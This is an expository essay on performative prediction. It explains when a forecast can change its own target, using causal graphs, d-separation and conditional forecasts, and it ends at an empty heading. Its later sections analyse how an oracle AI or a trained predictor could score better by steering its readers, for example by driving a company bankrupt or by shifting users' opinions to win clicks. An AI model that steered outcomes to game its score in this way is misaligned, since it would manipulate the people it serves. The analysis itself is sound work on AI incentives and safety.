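# How the choice of target variable decides whether a forecast can change what it forecasts

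## Why some forecasts change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast can affect some outcomes but not others. A hurricane goes where the surrounding winds push it, whatever track a weather service publishes. A forecast of deaths from the same storm draws on much the same data, but publishing it can change the number of deaths, because people on the coast who see it may drive inland.

Whether a forecast can change what it forecasts may depend on the exact quantity the forecaster chooses. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have written about such effects for about a century. Most of them explained the difference by subject, saying that forecasts change what people do but not what nature does. The hurricane fits that explanation badly, because some forecasts about the same hurricane can change what they forecast and others can't.

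### Targets, settlement rules and scores

A forecast's *target variable*, or target for short, is the quantity it is about. "How bad will the hurricane be?" has no target until someone specifies what counts as bad, where, and by when. "How many deaths in Florida will the state's medical examiners attribute to the hurricane within thirty days of landfall?" has one because it includes a *settlement rule*, a statement of which record decides the answer and on what date. Changing the settlement rule can change the target. The number of drownings during the storm depends largely on who leaves beforehand, which a forecast can affect. If the count also includes deaths from heat during the power cuts afterwards, it also depends on generators, repair crews and neighbours who check on the elderly, and a forecast can affect all of those too.

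A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a forecast against the outcome. The widely used Brier score counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the forecast probability. A forecaster who says 80 percent gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 80 percent does best, on average, by saying 80 percent, so people who pay for forecasts like the rule.

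That guarantee assumes that announcing a forecast doesn't change the chance of the event. Suppose that announcing 80 percent would leave the chance at 80 percent, but announcing 100 percent would make the event certain. The average penalty would then be 0.16 for a forecast of 80 percent and zero for a forecast of 100 percent. The forecaster can improve the score by changing the chance of the event instead of understanding it better. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the first approach steering and the second learning. Their survey covers machine learning, in which programs learn to predict from data. They split the error of a model in use into the error it would have made under existing conditions and the change in error caused by its use. For example, an online platform can get better at predicting what its customers want, or it can push their consumption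 toward what it already predicts well.

The same two routes matter for an *oracle AI*, an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. It does not send emails, place orders or run machinery, so its answers affect the world mainly through the people who read them. This restriction removes many ways of doing harm, but steering is still possible, because a system scored on a target its readers can affect may score better by giving an answer that influences what they do.

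### How a forecast reaches its target

A forecast usually affects its target in four steps: somebody publishes it, an audience believes it, the audience acts, and the action alters the outcome. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, the philosopher of science Kopec (2011) gives an example. An economist's theories imply that Smith's bank will soon collapse. The theories are worthless, and the bank would be fine if the economist kept quiet. But the economist publishes the prediction, customers hear of it and rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank runs out of liquid assets and collapses. Kopec asks whether the collapse is evidence for the theories. If publication was enough to bring the bank down, it is not, because the bank would have collapsed whether the theories were true or false.

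Any of the steps can fail. The economist may never publish the paper, the customers may not believe it, or they may believe it but leave their money in the bank because the state insures their deposits. In each case the forecast has no effect on the bank, even though its subject is still social.

A forecast can also change the likely outcome by influencing only a few people. In another of Kopec's examples, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in a presidential election, and the only ten undecided voters will each decide by tossing a coin. Smith loses only if all ten tosses favor Jones, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9 percent. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones. Jones now leads by nine votes and has a more than 99.9 percent chance of winning.

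In real cases, a forecast's effect is harder to isolate because the forecast is rarely its audience's only source of information. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) examines prediction markets, exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. It finds the feedback from price to outcome strongest where the traders who watch a price also largely determine the outcome, and it rejects the looser idea that pricing an outcome makes it happen. Political donors and journalists, by contrast, react to polls, party data and debate performances as well as market odds, and how much the odds add is still an open empirical question.

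A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if it makes itself more likely to come true and *self-defeating* if it makes itself less likely to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a film, it displays the film prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, it sends drivers there, and the traffic builds up.

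### The habit of sorting by field

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, made the first thorough case against forecasting people. In 1928 he argued that economists could not chart the course of the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, though many of them hoped the new statistics would let them. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reconstruct his objection, an economic forecast with enough authority and reach will cause economic activity that changes the outcome it forecast. Correcting the forecast for this reaction does not obviously help, since people will react to the corrected version too. Morgenstern compared the problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man's best move depends on what he thinks the other expects. He held that the problem affected social predictions in general and distinguished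 them from predictions of natural events.

His conclusion was too strong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can account for people's reaction to it and still come true, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps. In the navigation example, a forecast of an empty road might fill it to 90 percent of capacity, with each percentage point of predicted traffic reducing actual traffic by 0.8 of a point. A forecast of 30 percent then produces 66 percent, a forecast of 70 percent produces 34, and a forecast of 50 percent produces 50. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called a *fixed point*.

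The fixed point counters Morgenstern's claim that economic forecasts must fail, but his observation about cause and effect still holds, because a different forecast would have led to different traffic on the road. A forecast can be perfectly accurate and still have helped to produce its outcome, so a forecaster's record of accuracy does not show that the forecasts had no effect on the target.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the name "Oedipus effect" to the influence of a theory, expectation or prediction on the event it describes (Popper, 1962, *Conjectures and Refutations*). In the myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. His parents abandon him as an infant to prevent it, so he grows up without knowing his father and later kills him. Popper had in mind psychoanalysts, whose expectations could shape what their patients reported and even dreamed, and who then counted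 the reports as confirmation.

For a time Popper, who named the effect, also thought that it separated the social from the natural sciences. He later changed his mind, pointing out in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that expectations often help to bring about what somebody expects in biology too, even in molecular biology. He was considering which sciences the effect occurs in, and did not go on to ask which quantities within a science it can influence.

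In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) describes the Last National Bank, a flourishing bank that fails in 1932 because enough depositors believe a false rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Merton concludes that public predictions become part of the situation they describe, and that this is "peculiar to human affairs". Astronomers' predictions about the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton reserves "self-fulfilling prophecy" for beliefs that start out false. In a footnote, he describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which prevents its own fulfilment.

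Other writers also separate forecasts about nature from forecasts about people. The economist Ludwig von Mises held, in the Mises Institute's *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, that expectations do not affect nature, while a forecast about human action may fail because it leads people to prevent the event. The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularised a distinction between "level one" chaotic systems, such as the weather, which do not react to predictions about them, and "level two" systems, such as markets, which do. BusinessLIVE's *Rand’s role as a risk barometer* (2018) applies this distinction to currencies. Harari imagines a program that forecasts tomorrow's oil price perfectly. Traders would act on the forecast at once, moving today's price to the predicted level. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of machine learning research, similarly holds that predictions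 affect their outcomes whenever they concern people.

### From fields to target variables

All of these writers were right about their own examples. The division works fairly well as a rule of thumb because people, unlike comets, can read a forecast. But the examples change both the field and the kind of quantity being forecast, as when Merton compares an orbit with the survival of a bank. The rule begins to fail when we hold the field steady and change only the kind of quantity.

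In Merton's story, the Last National Bank was solvent on Tuesday night, and no rumour on Wednesday could change that. An auditor forecasting what Tuesday's accounts would show had an *isolated target*, roughly one whose chances are the same whichever forecast the forecaster issues. Whether the bank would still be open on Friday was a *reflexive target*, one whose chances depend on the forecast. The rumour gained its force by blurring the difference between these targets, so that a false claim about the bank's position on Tuesday had come true by Friday. Both targets concern banking and people's money, so the subject matter does not distinguish them.

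The same distinction applies in astronomy. The comet's orbit is isolated, but the number of people who watch the comet is not, because astronomers' forecasts tell them when to look. Even an orbit can become reflexive if somebody can change it. A forecast that an asteroid will strike a city is purely astronomical, but a space agency with a suitable probe and enough years of warning might make it false. Von Mises was right that expecting an event does not itself change nature, but people who expect an event may act to change it, for example by building a dam to prevent a flood.

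Predictions about people do not always affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a program that estimates a person's date of birth from an X-ray of the hand does not change that date.

The thesis to test is that individual target variables, rather than whole fields, are isolated or reflexive, and that a single field often contains both kinds. Knowing the field still helps somewhat, since it is a clue to whether anyone is likely to be able to act on the quantity. Knowing how the target is defined helps more, because the definition fixes which events count and when the counting stops. Whether a target is isolated also depends on who receives the forecast, how long they have to act and what they can do, as the asteroid example shows.

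In weather forecasting, the rain that falls on a valley over the next two days is isolated, but the level of the valley's reservoir is reflexive if its operators read the forecast and release water early. In medicine, a forecast of a lab result cannot alter a blood sample taken yesterday, but a forecast that the same patient will develop diabetes within five years may lead to treatment that prevents it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that preventing the predicted outcome can be the purpose of a medical prediction. In economics, past births almost entirely determine how many of a country's residents will turn sixty-five next year, but fewer people may retire if a forecast of mass retirement persuades the government to pay older workers to keep working.

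## What counts as a reflexive or an isolated target

Saying that a reflexive target's chances depend on the forecast does not settle whether anyone has to believe the forecast, whether the audience has to be human, or whether the comparison is with a different forecast or with no forecast. Philosophers of science have argued about these questions since the 1950s. They were trying to define reflexive *predictions*, but most of their disagreements also apply to reflexive targets.

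### Buck's wheat growers

The philosopher Roger Buck (1963), in *Reflexive Predictions*, used a case that was already a standard one. An agricultural economist foresees an oversupply of wheat and a sharp drop in its price. The growers hear the forecast, believe it and switch so much land to other uses that the oversupply never appears. The price may even rise a little. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes the four conditions that Buck set for calling a prediction reflexive. In plainer words, they are:

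1. The prediction would have had a different truth-value if its dissemination had been different, for example if the economist had kept it private.
2. Its actual status, public or private, was causally necessary for the people involved to hold beliefs that affected the outcome.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about its dissemination or the consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected by the predictor or by the people discussing the case.

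The wheat forecast meets the first three conditions, and it meets the fourth if the growers' response surprises the economist. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, thought Buck was right to include an idea of normal conditions, since people who call a prediction reflexive tacitly treat the audience's reaction as a disturbance. But the fourth condition makes reflexivity depend on what observers expect. If growers responded to the forecast every year and economists came to expect it, the forecast would stop being reflexive, though it would change the harvest as much as before. The fourth condition is therefore unnecessary for deciding whether a forecast changes the price of wheat.

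### From truth-values to probabilities

George Romanos (1973) dropped the conditions about surprise and beliefs. He defined a prediction as reflexive if its "formulation/dissemination style" is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Formulation is how someone expresses the prediction, such as in English or Japanese, and dissemination is how it spreads, such as by television or word of mouth. Mary Vetterling (1976) kept dissemination but left out formulation.

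Kopec doesn't require a forecast to be announced either, because he treats a prediction as an abstract claim that people can express in many ways. For example, when a school puts a new pupil in the reading group for poor performers, anyone who knows what the group is for can tell that the school predicts the pupil will read poorly.

Kopec's larger change concerns causation. Romanos had in mind cases where publishing the prediction is enough to bring about the event. Kopec objects that the event might have happened anyway, in which case the prediction did not fulfil itself, and that requiring publication to be enough rules out any case involving chance. In his example of a presidential election, the broadcast does not guarantee a win for Jones, because all ten coin tosses could still favor Smith. He therefore calls a prediction *strongly reflexive* if disseminating it is enough to switch its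 truth-value, and *weakly reflexive*, which is a matter of degree, if disseminating it changes the probability of the predicted event.

In Kopec's bank example, the collapse was no evidence for the economist's theories. When publishing a forecast only changes the odds of an outcome, the outcome can be weaker or stronger evidence for the forecaster's theory than it would have been without publication, or even count against it. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a fair coin to choose between candidates X and Y, and an analyst whose theory is that A will vote for X. If the analyst doesn't publish the forecast, X wins with probability 3/4 when the theory is right and 1/4 when it is wrong, so a win for X favors the theory by three to one.

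Now the analyst announces over a loudspeaker that X will win. If this persuades B to vote for X, a win favors the theory by only two to one. Suppose instead that the announcement leads A to vote first, and that B and C rally to X only if A has chosen Y. Then X is certain to win when the theory is wrong, and a win counts slightly against the theory. If B and C rally to X only when A has chosen X, a win favors the theory by four to one. In all three versions the announcement makes a win for X more likely, but to correct for it the analyst also has to know how each voter reacts.

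### Harel's two counts

Harel thinks Romanos, Vetterling and Kopec have made the definition too broad, and gives two invented cases to show it. In the first, a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some period. The prediction would have been too high, but editors report on it because they think it will interest their readers, without believing or disbelieving it. Their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. In the second, a scholar predicts how many articles will appear in journals that publish without editing or peer review. The prediction is one too high until the scholar publishes it in such a journal, which adds the missing article.

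Publication made both predictions true, so both are reflexive under the broad definition. Neither meets Buck's conditions, because nobody believed the prediction and acted on it. Harel agrees with Buck because he is interested in how people react to the content of a prediction, and in these cases they would not have needed to understand it.

His own account also has four conditions, which apply to a theory relative to its predictions and a set of agents. A theory is self-defeating for those agents if an earlier prediction about a variable was true but a later one is false, the agents believe the later prediction, their belief explains their reaction, and the reaction is sufficient to make the prediction false. A theory is self-fulfilling if the earlier prediction was false but the later one is true, and the agents' reaction, again explained by their belief, is sufficient to make it true.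 In the wheat case, the economist first tests the theory in private and finds that it predicts prices correctly. After publication, the growers come to believe it and grow less wheat, and the price ends up above the prediction. He uses belief instead of Buck's contrast between public and private because a theory can be public for years before anyone trusts it.

Harel compares earlier predictions with later ones because nobody can observe what would have happened if a forecast had stayed private, whereas a scientist can check whether the theory worked before people believed it. This test is useful, but it still requires a judgment about the unobserved alternative. A drought in the second period could also have raised the price, so to blame the growers' reaction, the economist has to judge what the price would have been without that reaction. The test also misses forecasts that take the audience's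 reaction into account and come true, as at a fixed point. Such a theory is right both before and after publication, so on Harel's account it is neither self-defeating nor self-fulfilling, even if it led the growers to replant half the country.

When there are many forecasts, an experimenter can assign them at random to find out what would have happened without them. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* recounts the best-known attempt, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. They gave the children of an elementary school an intelligence test and told teachers that it could identify pupils who were about to "bloom", but had actually picked about 20 percent of the children at random. Eight months later, across the school as a whole, those children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. The only systematic difference between the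 groups was what the teachers expected, so the comparison shows the forecast's effect without requiring a track record from before anyone believed it.

### Whether it takes people

Merton had claimed that self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions occur only in human affairs. In 1956 Grünbaum offered a guided missile as a counterexample. A computer predicts that a missile will miss its target on its present course. It sends this information to the missile as new instructions, and the missile changes course and hits the target. Grünbaum asked how this differs in principle from a forecast that leads wheat growers to change their plans.

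Buck replied that the missile follows commands, while the growers act on beliefs. Grünbaum answered that his example was aimed at Merton's account, not Buck's. Buck concluded that the two had been politely talking past each other. Harel agrees, and points out that each man's definition had already settled whether the missile counted as reflexive. Buck's conditions mention social actors, so no missile could meet them.

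Harel separates two claims that this debate had mixed together, which he calls the exclusivity theses. One is that the phenomenon occurs only in the human or social sciences. He rejects it because people can react to predictions from any science. His examples include an asteroid that an engineer deflects and the snow leopard. Some decades ago, many scientists thought the snow leopard would probably die out soon. By Harel's account, governments and conservation groups responded, the population stabilised, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the species no longer endangered. The people who reacted to the forecast were not its subject, so the leopards did not need to know about it.

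The change of status is weaker evidence than Harel suggests, because a species can also move to a safer category when better surveys find animals that earlier ones missed. His argument still holds, since it requires only one case in which a zoological prediction leads people to save some animals. The example includes both kinds of target. Nobody could change the number of snow leopards alive on the day of the forecast, but the number alive thirty years later depended partly on what governments did.

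The other thesis is that the phenomenon occurs only where human beings are involved. Harel considers this true in fact but false in principle. He thinks only agents can react to beliefs, and as far as he knows humans are the only agents that do so in pursuit of their goals, but he sees no reason why animals, aliens, robots or advanced AI systems could not. His answer, like Buck's, depends on his requirement of belief. Without that requirement, there are ordinary counterexamples. A shop's computer can predict that a customer will want a product and automatically display an advertisement for it, and the customer may then buy it. The customer is human, but it is the computer that acts on the prediction, and the effect on sales is the same whether or not the computer believes anything.

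### A definition for targets

A useful test of whether a forecast can change its own target keeps Kopec's probabilities and Harel's insistence on naming the agents, but drops the requirement of belief. For a given audience, time span and set of actions open to that audience, a target is *reflexive* if the choice of forecast changes the probability of at least one outcome, and *isolated* otherwise.

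Let P<sub>f</sub>(y) be the probability of outcome y when the forecaster issues forecast f and everything up to that moment stays the same. The target is isolated if P<sub>f</sub>(y) = P<sub>g</sub>(y) for every outcome y and every pair of forecasts f and g that the forecaster could issue. Earlier conditions must stay the same because a forecast can be correlated with an outcome without affecting it. Rain falls more often on days when forecasters announce it, but only because they can see the clouds. If they had announced sunshine under the same clouds, it would have rained just as much.

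This definition also covers probabilistic forecasts, which Kopec left for later work. "There is a 90 percent chance that X will win" does not become false if X loses, so it has no truth-value that publishing it could change. But one can still ask whether announcing 90 percent instead of 60 percent changes X's chance of winning.

Whether a target is reflexive depends on comparing its value under one possible forecast with its value under another, and this test sorts Harel's cases more finely than either side of the dispute did. The scholar's article adds one to the journal count whatever number it predicts, so the count is isolated among published forecasts. If the scholar may also stay silent, silence counts as a possible forecast and the count becomes reflexive, because publishing raises it by exactly one article. The newspaper count is isolated if editors would give the prediction equal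 coverage whatever the number. If a startling number would get more coverage than a dull one, the count is reflexive, even though no editor believes either number.

In Grünbaum's case, where the missile lands is a reflexive target as long as the steering uses the computer's forecast. Where it *would* land if it kept its present course is a different target that no later change of course affects.

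Some forecasts help to produce an outcome that would have happened anyway. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a teacher who expects a student to succeed and so sets harder exercises. The exercises motivate the student, who does well, but without them the student would have found some other motivation and done just as well. The article counts the prediction as self-fulfilling because it helped cause the success, just as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one. Under the definition above, the student's success is isolated, because no other forecast would have changed its chance. That is the right classification for someone worried about steering, but it means that an isolated target can still have a forecast among its causes.

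Whether a target is reflexive or isolated depends on the three things held fixed at the start. If the economist seals the wheat forecast in an envelope, nobody can act on it, so the harvest is isolated. If growers read it before sowing, they can plant something else, so the harvest is reflexive. If they read it a week before harvesting, they can do little to change the tonnage, so the harvest is nearly isolated. The price can still respond to the forecast at that point, because traders can buy and sell within minutes. Growers who have signed contracts to deliver a fixed amount of wheat may believe the forecast before sowing and still sow as planned.

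### The target, the world, the record and the incentive

A forecast of an isolated target can still do harm. Suppose a seismologist wrongly announces that a strong earthquake will strike a seaside resort within the week. The hotels empty, but the announcement has no effect on the fault under the town. The number of hotel guests that week would have been a reflexive target for the same announcement, though the seismologist might not have thought of it as a target.

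The alarm might also change how people record the outcome. Nervous residents may report a passing lorry as a tremor, so the alarm can affect a forecast of whether residents will report feeling one, but it is much less likely to affect a forecast of what a seismometer will register. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* draws the same distinction with a classroom example. A teacher who expects a student to succeed may teach the student better, which changes the student's work, or may only grade the same work more generously. Generous grading can affect whether the student "succeeds", but hardly whether the student gets at least forty of fifty multiple-choice questions right.

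The settlement rule determines whether an effect on the record is also an effect on the target. In a thought experiment from the same article, police captains receive daily predictions of crime hotspots that a software fault has made essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime than they otherwise would, so the worthless predictions seem to come true. Another uses the predictions only to share out the hard shifts, without changing patrol levels, and soon notices that they don't match the crime figures. The first captain's deployments have changed the target if it is recorded crime. If the target is the number of crimes people commit, the deployments may have left it unchanged but distorted the only figures available for checking the forecast.

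A record can also change because people know they are being studied, even without a forecast. In *Reactivity in the human sciences*, Marchionni, Zahle and Godman (2024) distinguish reactions to being studied, such as an interviewee saying what the interviewer seems to want to hear, from reactions to published results.

Whether a forecaster has an incentive to exploit these effects depends on the forecaster's rewards. If the seismologist's only reward is a Brier score on whether the earthquake happens, the best policy is to announce an honest probability, because no announcement can change whether it happens. If the seismologist has also bet that shares in the hotels will fall, a false alarm could pay well even though the target is isolated. Isolation therefore removes the motive to issue a dishonest forecast in order to make the outcome match it, but leaves any motive that comes from the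 forecast's other effects.

Forecasts can also have strong effects that nobody wants to exploit. When neurological tests suggest that a patient in a coma will do badly, doctors may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Everyone involved knows that the prognosis will influence the outcome, and nobody wants the patient to die just to make the prediction accurate. But once the patient has died, nobody can find out if the prognosis was wrong.

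### Interactive kinds and Goodhart's law

Reflexivity overlaps with a better-known idea, the philosopher Ian Hacking's *interactive kinds*, which are categories that change the people they describe. People who learn that scientists have put them in a category may adopt or resist the behavior associated with it, until the old description no longer fits and scientists have to revise it. This loop doesn't require a forecast of any particular event, and it changes the category itself.

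Hacking thought such loops set human categories apart from natural ones. Marchionni and colleagues report several objections, including one from the philosopher Harriet Fagerberg about breast cancer. Classifying the disease does not alter the uncontrolled cell division that causes it, but stigma can affect when women seek help and when doctors diagnose them, and therefore how many die. So only some features of the disease respond to its classification.

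Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people treat it as a target, in the sense of a goal. If a government rewards hospitals for short waiting lists, some may shorten them by making it harder to join. The reward causes this distortion even without a forecast, but a forecast can have the same result if someone's bonus depends on meeting it.

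## Reading isolation off a causal graph

To tell whether a target is isolated, a forecaster has to compare the target's probability under different forecasts. But the forecaster issues only one forecast for each hurricane and cannot rerun the storm with another. A *causal graph* can be used instead of this experiment. It is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Drawing one requires knowing which variables affect which, but not by how much.

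### A graph of one hurricane

Imagine a hurricane approaching a coastal town. The *atmosphere* is the state of the air and sea when the forecaster starts work. The *track* is the path the storm takes, and the *wind* is the strongest wind in the town. The *forecast* is what the weather service announces. *Evacuation* is the share of residents who leave before the storm arrives, *sheltering* is how well the others protect themselves at home, and *deaths* is the number of residents the storm kills. The arrows form three chains:

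- atmosphere → track → wind → deaths
- atmosphere → forecast → evacuation → deaths
- forecast → sheltering → deaths

Each variable's value depends on the variables with arrows into it and on chance factors outside the graph. Suppose we replace the forecast with a different one. The atmosphere does not depend on the forecast, so it stays the same. The track depends only on the atmosphere and chance, so it stays the same too, and so does the wind. Evacuation and sheltering do depend on the forecast, so they may change, and deaths may change with them.

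The first criterion is that a target is isolated if no *directed path* runs to it from the forecast. A directed path is a route that follows the arrows from tail to head. The atmosphere, the track and the wind are therefore isolated, while evacuation, sheltering and deaths can all be reflexive. The forecast itself can also be reflexive, since a service that predicts its own announcement will be right whatever it announces. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a paper on intention in AI systems, similarly concludes that an agent cannot cause an outcome, intentionally or otherwise, without a path from its decision to that outcome.

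The criterion does not exclude quantities that concern people. For example, the number of people who lived in the town last week meets it, because no arrow leads from today's forecast back to that number.

### Seeing a forecast and setting one

In the records of past storms, forecasts and tracks are correlated because the atmosphere affects both. A barometer, a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, also helps predict storms, but draining the mercury from its tube doesn't cause one.

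Whether a target is isolated depends on what happens when somebody *sets* the forecast. Statisticians write do(F = f) for setting the forecast F to the value f regardless of what would normally have determined it. On the graph, this erases every arrow into F and leaves the other arrows in place. The probability P<sub>f</sub>(y) in the definition of an isolated target is the probability of outcome y under do(F = f). If the service chose its storm forecasts at random for a season, they would no longer correlate with the storms' tracks, but they would still correlate with evacuation for as long as residents trusted the service.

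Weather services will not run that experiment, and their ordinary records may be a poor substitute. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang treat deploying a predictive program as an intervention on a causal graph, and ask when past data reveal its effect. The data generally do not reveal it if the program always makes the same prediction from the same inputs. If every storm of a certain kind received the same warning and killed few people, the storms may have been mild or the warning may have worked.

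Records can separate the two explanations if the predictions include some randomness or, under further assumptions, if they come in steps. For example, if the service issues a warning only above a certain expected wind speed, two almost identical storms on either side of that speed will receive different forecasts. Otherwise, whoever draws the graph has to rely on knowing how forecasts reach people and what people do with them.

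### Adding a condition to the forecast

Adding a condition to the forecast can sometimes isolate a reflexive target. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a forecaster who announces the probability that Covid-19 cases will be high. If the announced probability is above one half, policymakers impose social distancing and cases stay low. Otherwise, they do nothing and cases are high.

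No forecast can be correct here. A forecast above one half makes low cases certain, so the correct forecast would have been zero. A forecast of one half or less makes high cases certain, so the correct forecast would have been one. There is no fixed point because the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses one half.

Now suppose the forecaster announces a probability for each policy: cases will certainly be high without distancing, and certainly low with it. The policymakers choose distancing, cases stay low, and both statements are correct. The forecast still affected the number of cases by changing the policy, but it had no effect on what each policy would lead to.

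Boeken and colleagues call a target Y *forecast-invariant* given a condition A if, once A is known, the choice of forecast does not change Y's probabilities. In symbols, P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A). Climate scientists make forecasts of this conditional form when they predict global temperatures under several future emissions scenarios.

### When a condition blocks every path

The graph can also show whether a condition makes a target forecast-invariant. The test, *d-separation*, uses paths in a looser sense. A path is now any unbroken chain of arrows, whichever way they point. The blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, in *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), sets out the rules for when a path can carry a statistical connection between its ends:

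- In a chain such as forecast → evacuation → deaths, the path is open until one conditions on the middle variable. Once we know how many people left, the forecast has nothing to add by that route.
- In a fork such as forecast ← atmosphere → track, the path is also open until one conditions on the middle variable.
- Where two arrows meet head to head, as in forecast → evacuation ← car ownership, the path is blocked until one conditions on the middle variable, called a *collider*, or on something it affects. Conditioning then opens the path.

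Surprisingly, conditioning on a collider can make its causes dependent even if they are otherwise independent. For example, a town's forecast and its rate of car ownership may be unrelated, but both affect how many people evacuate. If we know that most of the town left, learning that the warning was mild makes it more likely that most residents own cars, because a mild warning does less to explain why they left.

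A condition d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Theorem 1 of Boeken and colleagues connects this property of the drawing to the existence of correct forecasts. It covers graphs in which the forecast may affect the condition A, the target Y or both, and in which no hidden cause affects both A and Y. For such a graph, these four statements are equivalent:

1. A d-separates the forecast from Y.
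2. Y given A is forecast-invariant, whatever the strengths of the effects in the graph.
3. A correct conditional forecast exists, whatever those strengths are.
4. A forecast that is correct at least for the conditions that can actually occur exists, whatever those strengths are.

If the condition blocks every path, the forecaster knows before measuring anything that a correct forecast exists. If even one path stays open, the theorem guarantees only that *some* version of the graph has no correct forecast. The proof builds one by passing a message down the open path, so that the outcome follows a particular distribution if the forecast leaves it out and a different one if the forecast includes it. Few audiences react this way, and a forecaster facing a milder reaction may still find a fixed point, so an open path is a reason to study how the audience reacts.

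### Two ways for evacuation to fail as a condition

Suppose first that people who stay at home take the same precautions whatever the service announces, so the graph has no arrow from forecast to sheltering. After we set the forecast, its only path to deaths is through evacuation. A statement such as "if 80 percent of residents leave, the chance of more than ten deaths is 5 percent" then has a forecast-invariant target.

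Restoring the arrow lets the forecast affect deaths through sheltering as well as evacuation. Eighty percent of residents might leave after a warning of catastrophic winds, and the same share might leave after a milder warning because the roads happen to be clear. After the first warning, those who stay board up their windows and move away from the water. After the second, they may go to bed as usual. The chance of deaths therefore differs even though evacuation is the same. The forecaster can block this route by also conditioning on sheltering, if it can be measured. But with ten levels of evacuation and ten of sheltering, the forecaster would have to give a hundred separate answers, one for each combination.

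A hidden cause creates a different problem. Suppose half the towns on a coast have mostly mobile residents, half have many frail ones, and nobody records which are which. After a strong warning, evacuation succeeds in every mobile town and half the frail towns. After a weak warning, it succeeds in half the mobile towns and none of the frail ones. Where evacuation fails, the chance of more than ten deaths is 30 percent in a mobile town and 60 percent in a frail one.

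A warning can change the probability of the target "more than ten deaths, if evacuation fails" by changing which towns fail to evacuate, without making the storm more dangerous in any of them. After a strong warning, only frail towns fail to evacuate, so the probability is 60 percent. After a weak warning, a third of the towns that fail are mobile and two thirds are frail, so the probability is 50 percent. On the graph, frailty and the forecast both have arrows into evacuation, which makes evacuation a collider. Conditioning on it opens a path from the forecast through frailty to deaths.

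Recording frailty and adding it to the condition would close the path. The forecaster could also change the condition from "if evacuation fails" to "if officials kept everyone at home". An enforced order would override residents' reasons for staying, so frailty would no longer affect who leaves. This second target is forecast-invariant, but nobody can check the forecast directly unless officials give the order.

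### Which variables a score can reward controlling

The first two criteria concern what a forecast can change, and a third concerns what the forecaster can gain from changing it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) add decision and utility nodes to the causal graph. Here, the decision is the choice of forecast and the utility is the forecaster's score. They then ask whether an agent that maximises its score has a reason to use its decision to control some other variable.

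Everitt and colleagues' test, applied to evacuation, starts with a service that already chooses its forecasts to maximize its expected score. The test then gives evacuation the value it would have had under some other forecast, while everything else responds to the forecast the service actually issued. If the expected score changes, and would change for every optimal way of choosing forecasts, the service has what they call an *instrumental control incentive* on evacuation. They prove that a graph allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the score.

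If the score depends on the forecast and the track, the path from the forecast through its readers never reaches the score. The forecast may lead everyone on the coast to evacuate, but nothing that happens there can improve the score. If the score depends on deaths, paths run from the forecast through evacuation and sheltering to deaths and then to the score, so the service might gain by influencing any of the three. It would also gain if it could calm the wind, but no path leads from the forecast to the wind. In the earlier seismologist example, the bet against the hotels added a second reward, and a path ran from the forecast through the hotel guests to that reward.

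Designers can sometimes remove a path by changing what the score depends on. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a program chooses posts for a user and receives a reward for each click. The posts can change the user's opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks, so the program may get more reward by choosing posts that stir up strong emotions. The incentive to change opinions disappears if the reward is based on a separate model's estimate of what the user would have clicked on before their opinions changed. It returns if that model also learns from the changes that earlier posts caused.

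For a program that learns, the relevant score is usually the one it received in training. In ordinary supervised learning, the program learns from examples whose correct answers do not depend on its output, so no path runs from its output through the world to its score. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, expect such a program to keep behaving as if its answers had no effect, even if people later act on them. Their contrasting example is a program that predicts share prices and learns from prices set after traders have read its predictions. That program can earn a full reward by driving a company into bankruptcy.

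In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes are less confident about ordinary supervised learning. If no training example shows a prediction affecting its outcome, a program that ignores its own influence can fit the examples as well as one that would exploit it. The graph of the training process shows that training did not reward steering, but not which of the two programs it produced.

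### Why an honest conditional forecast can score worse

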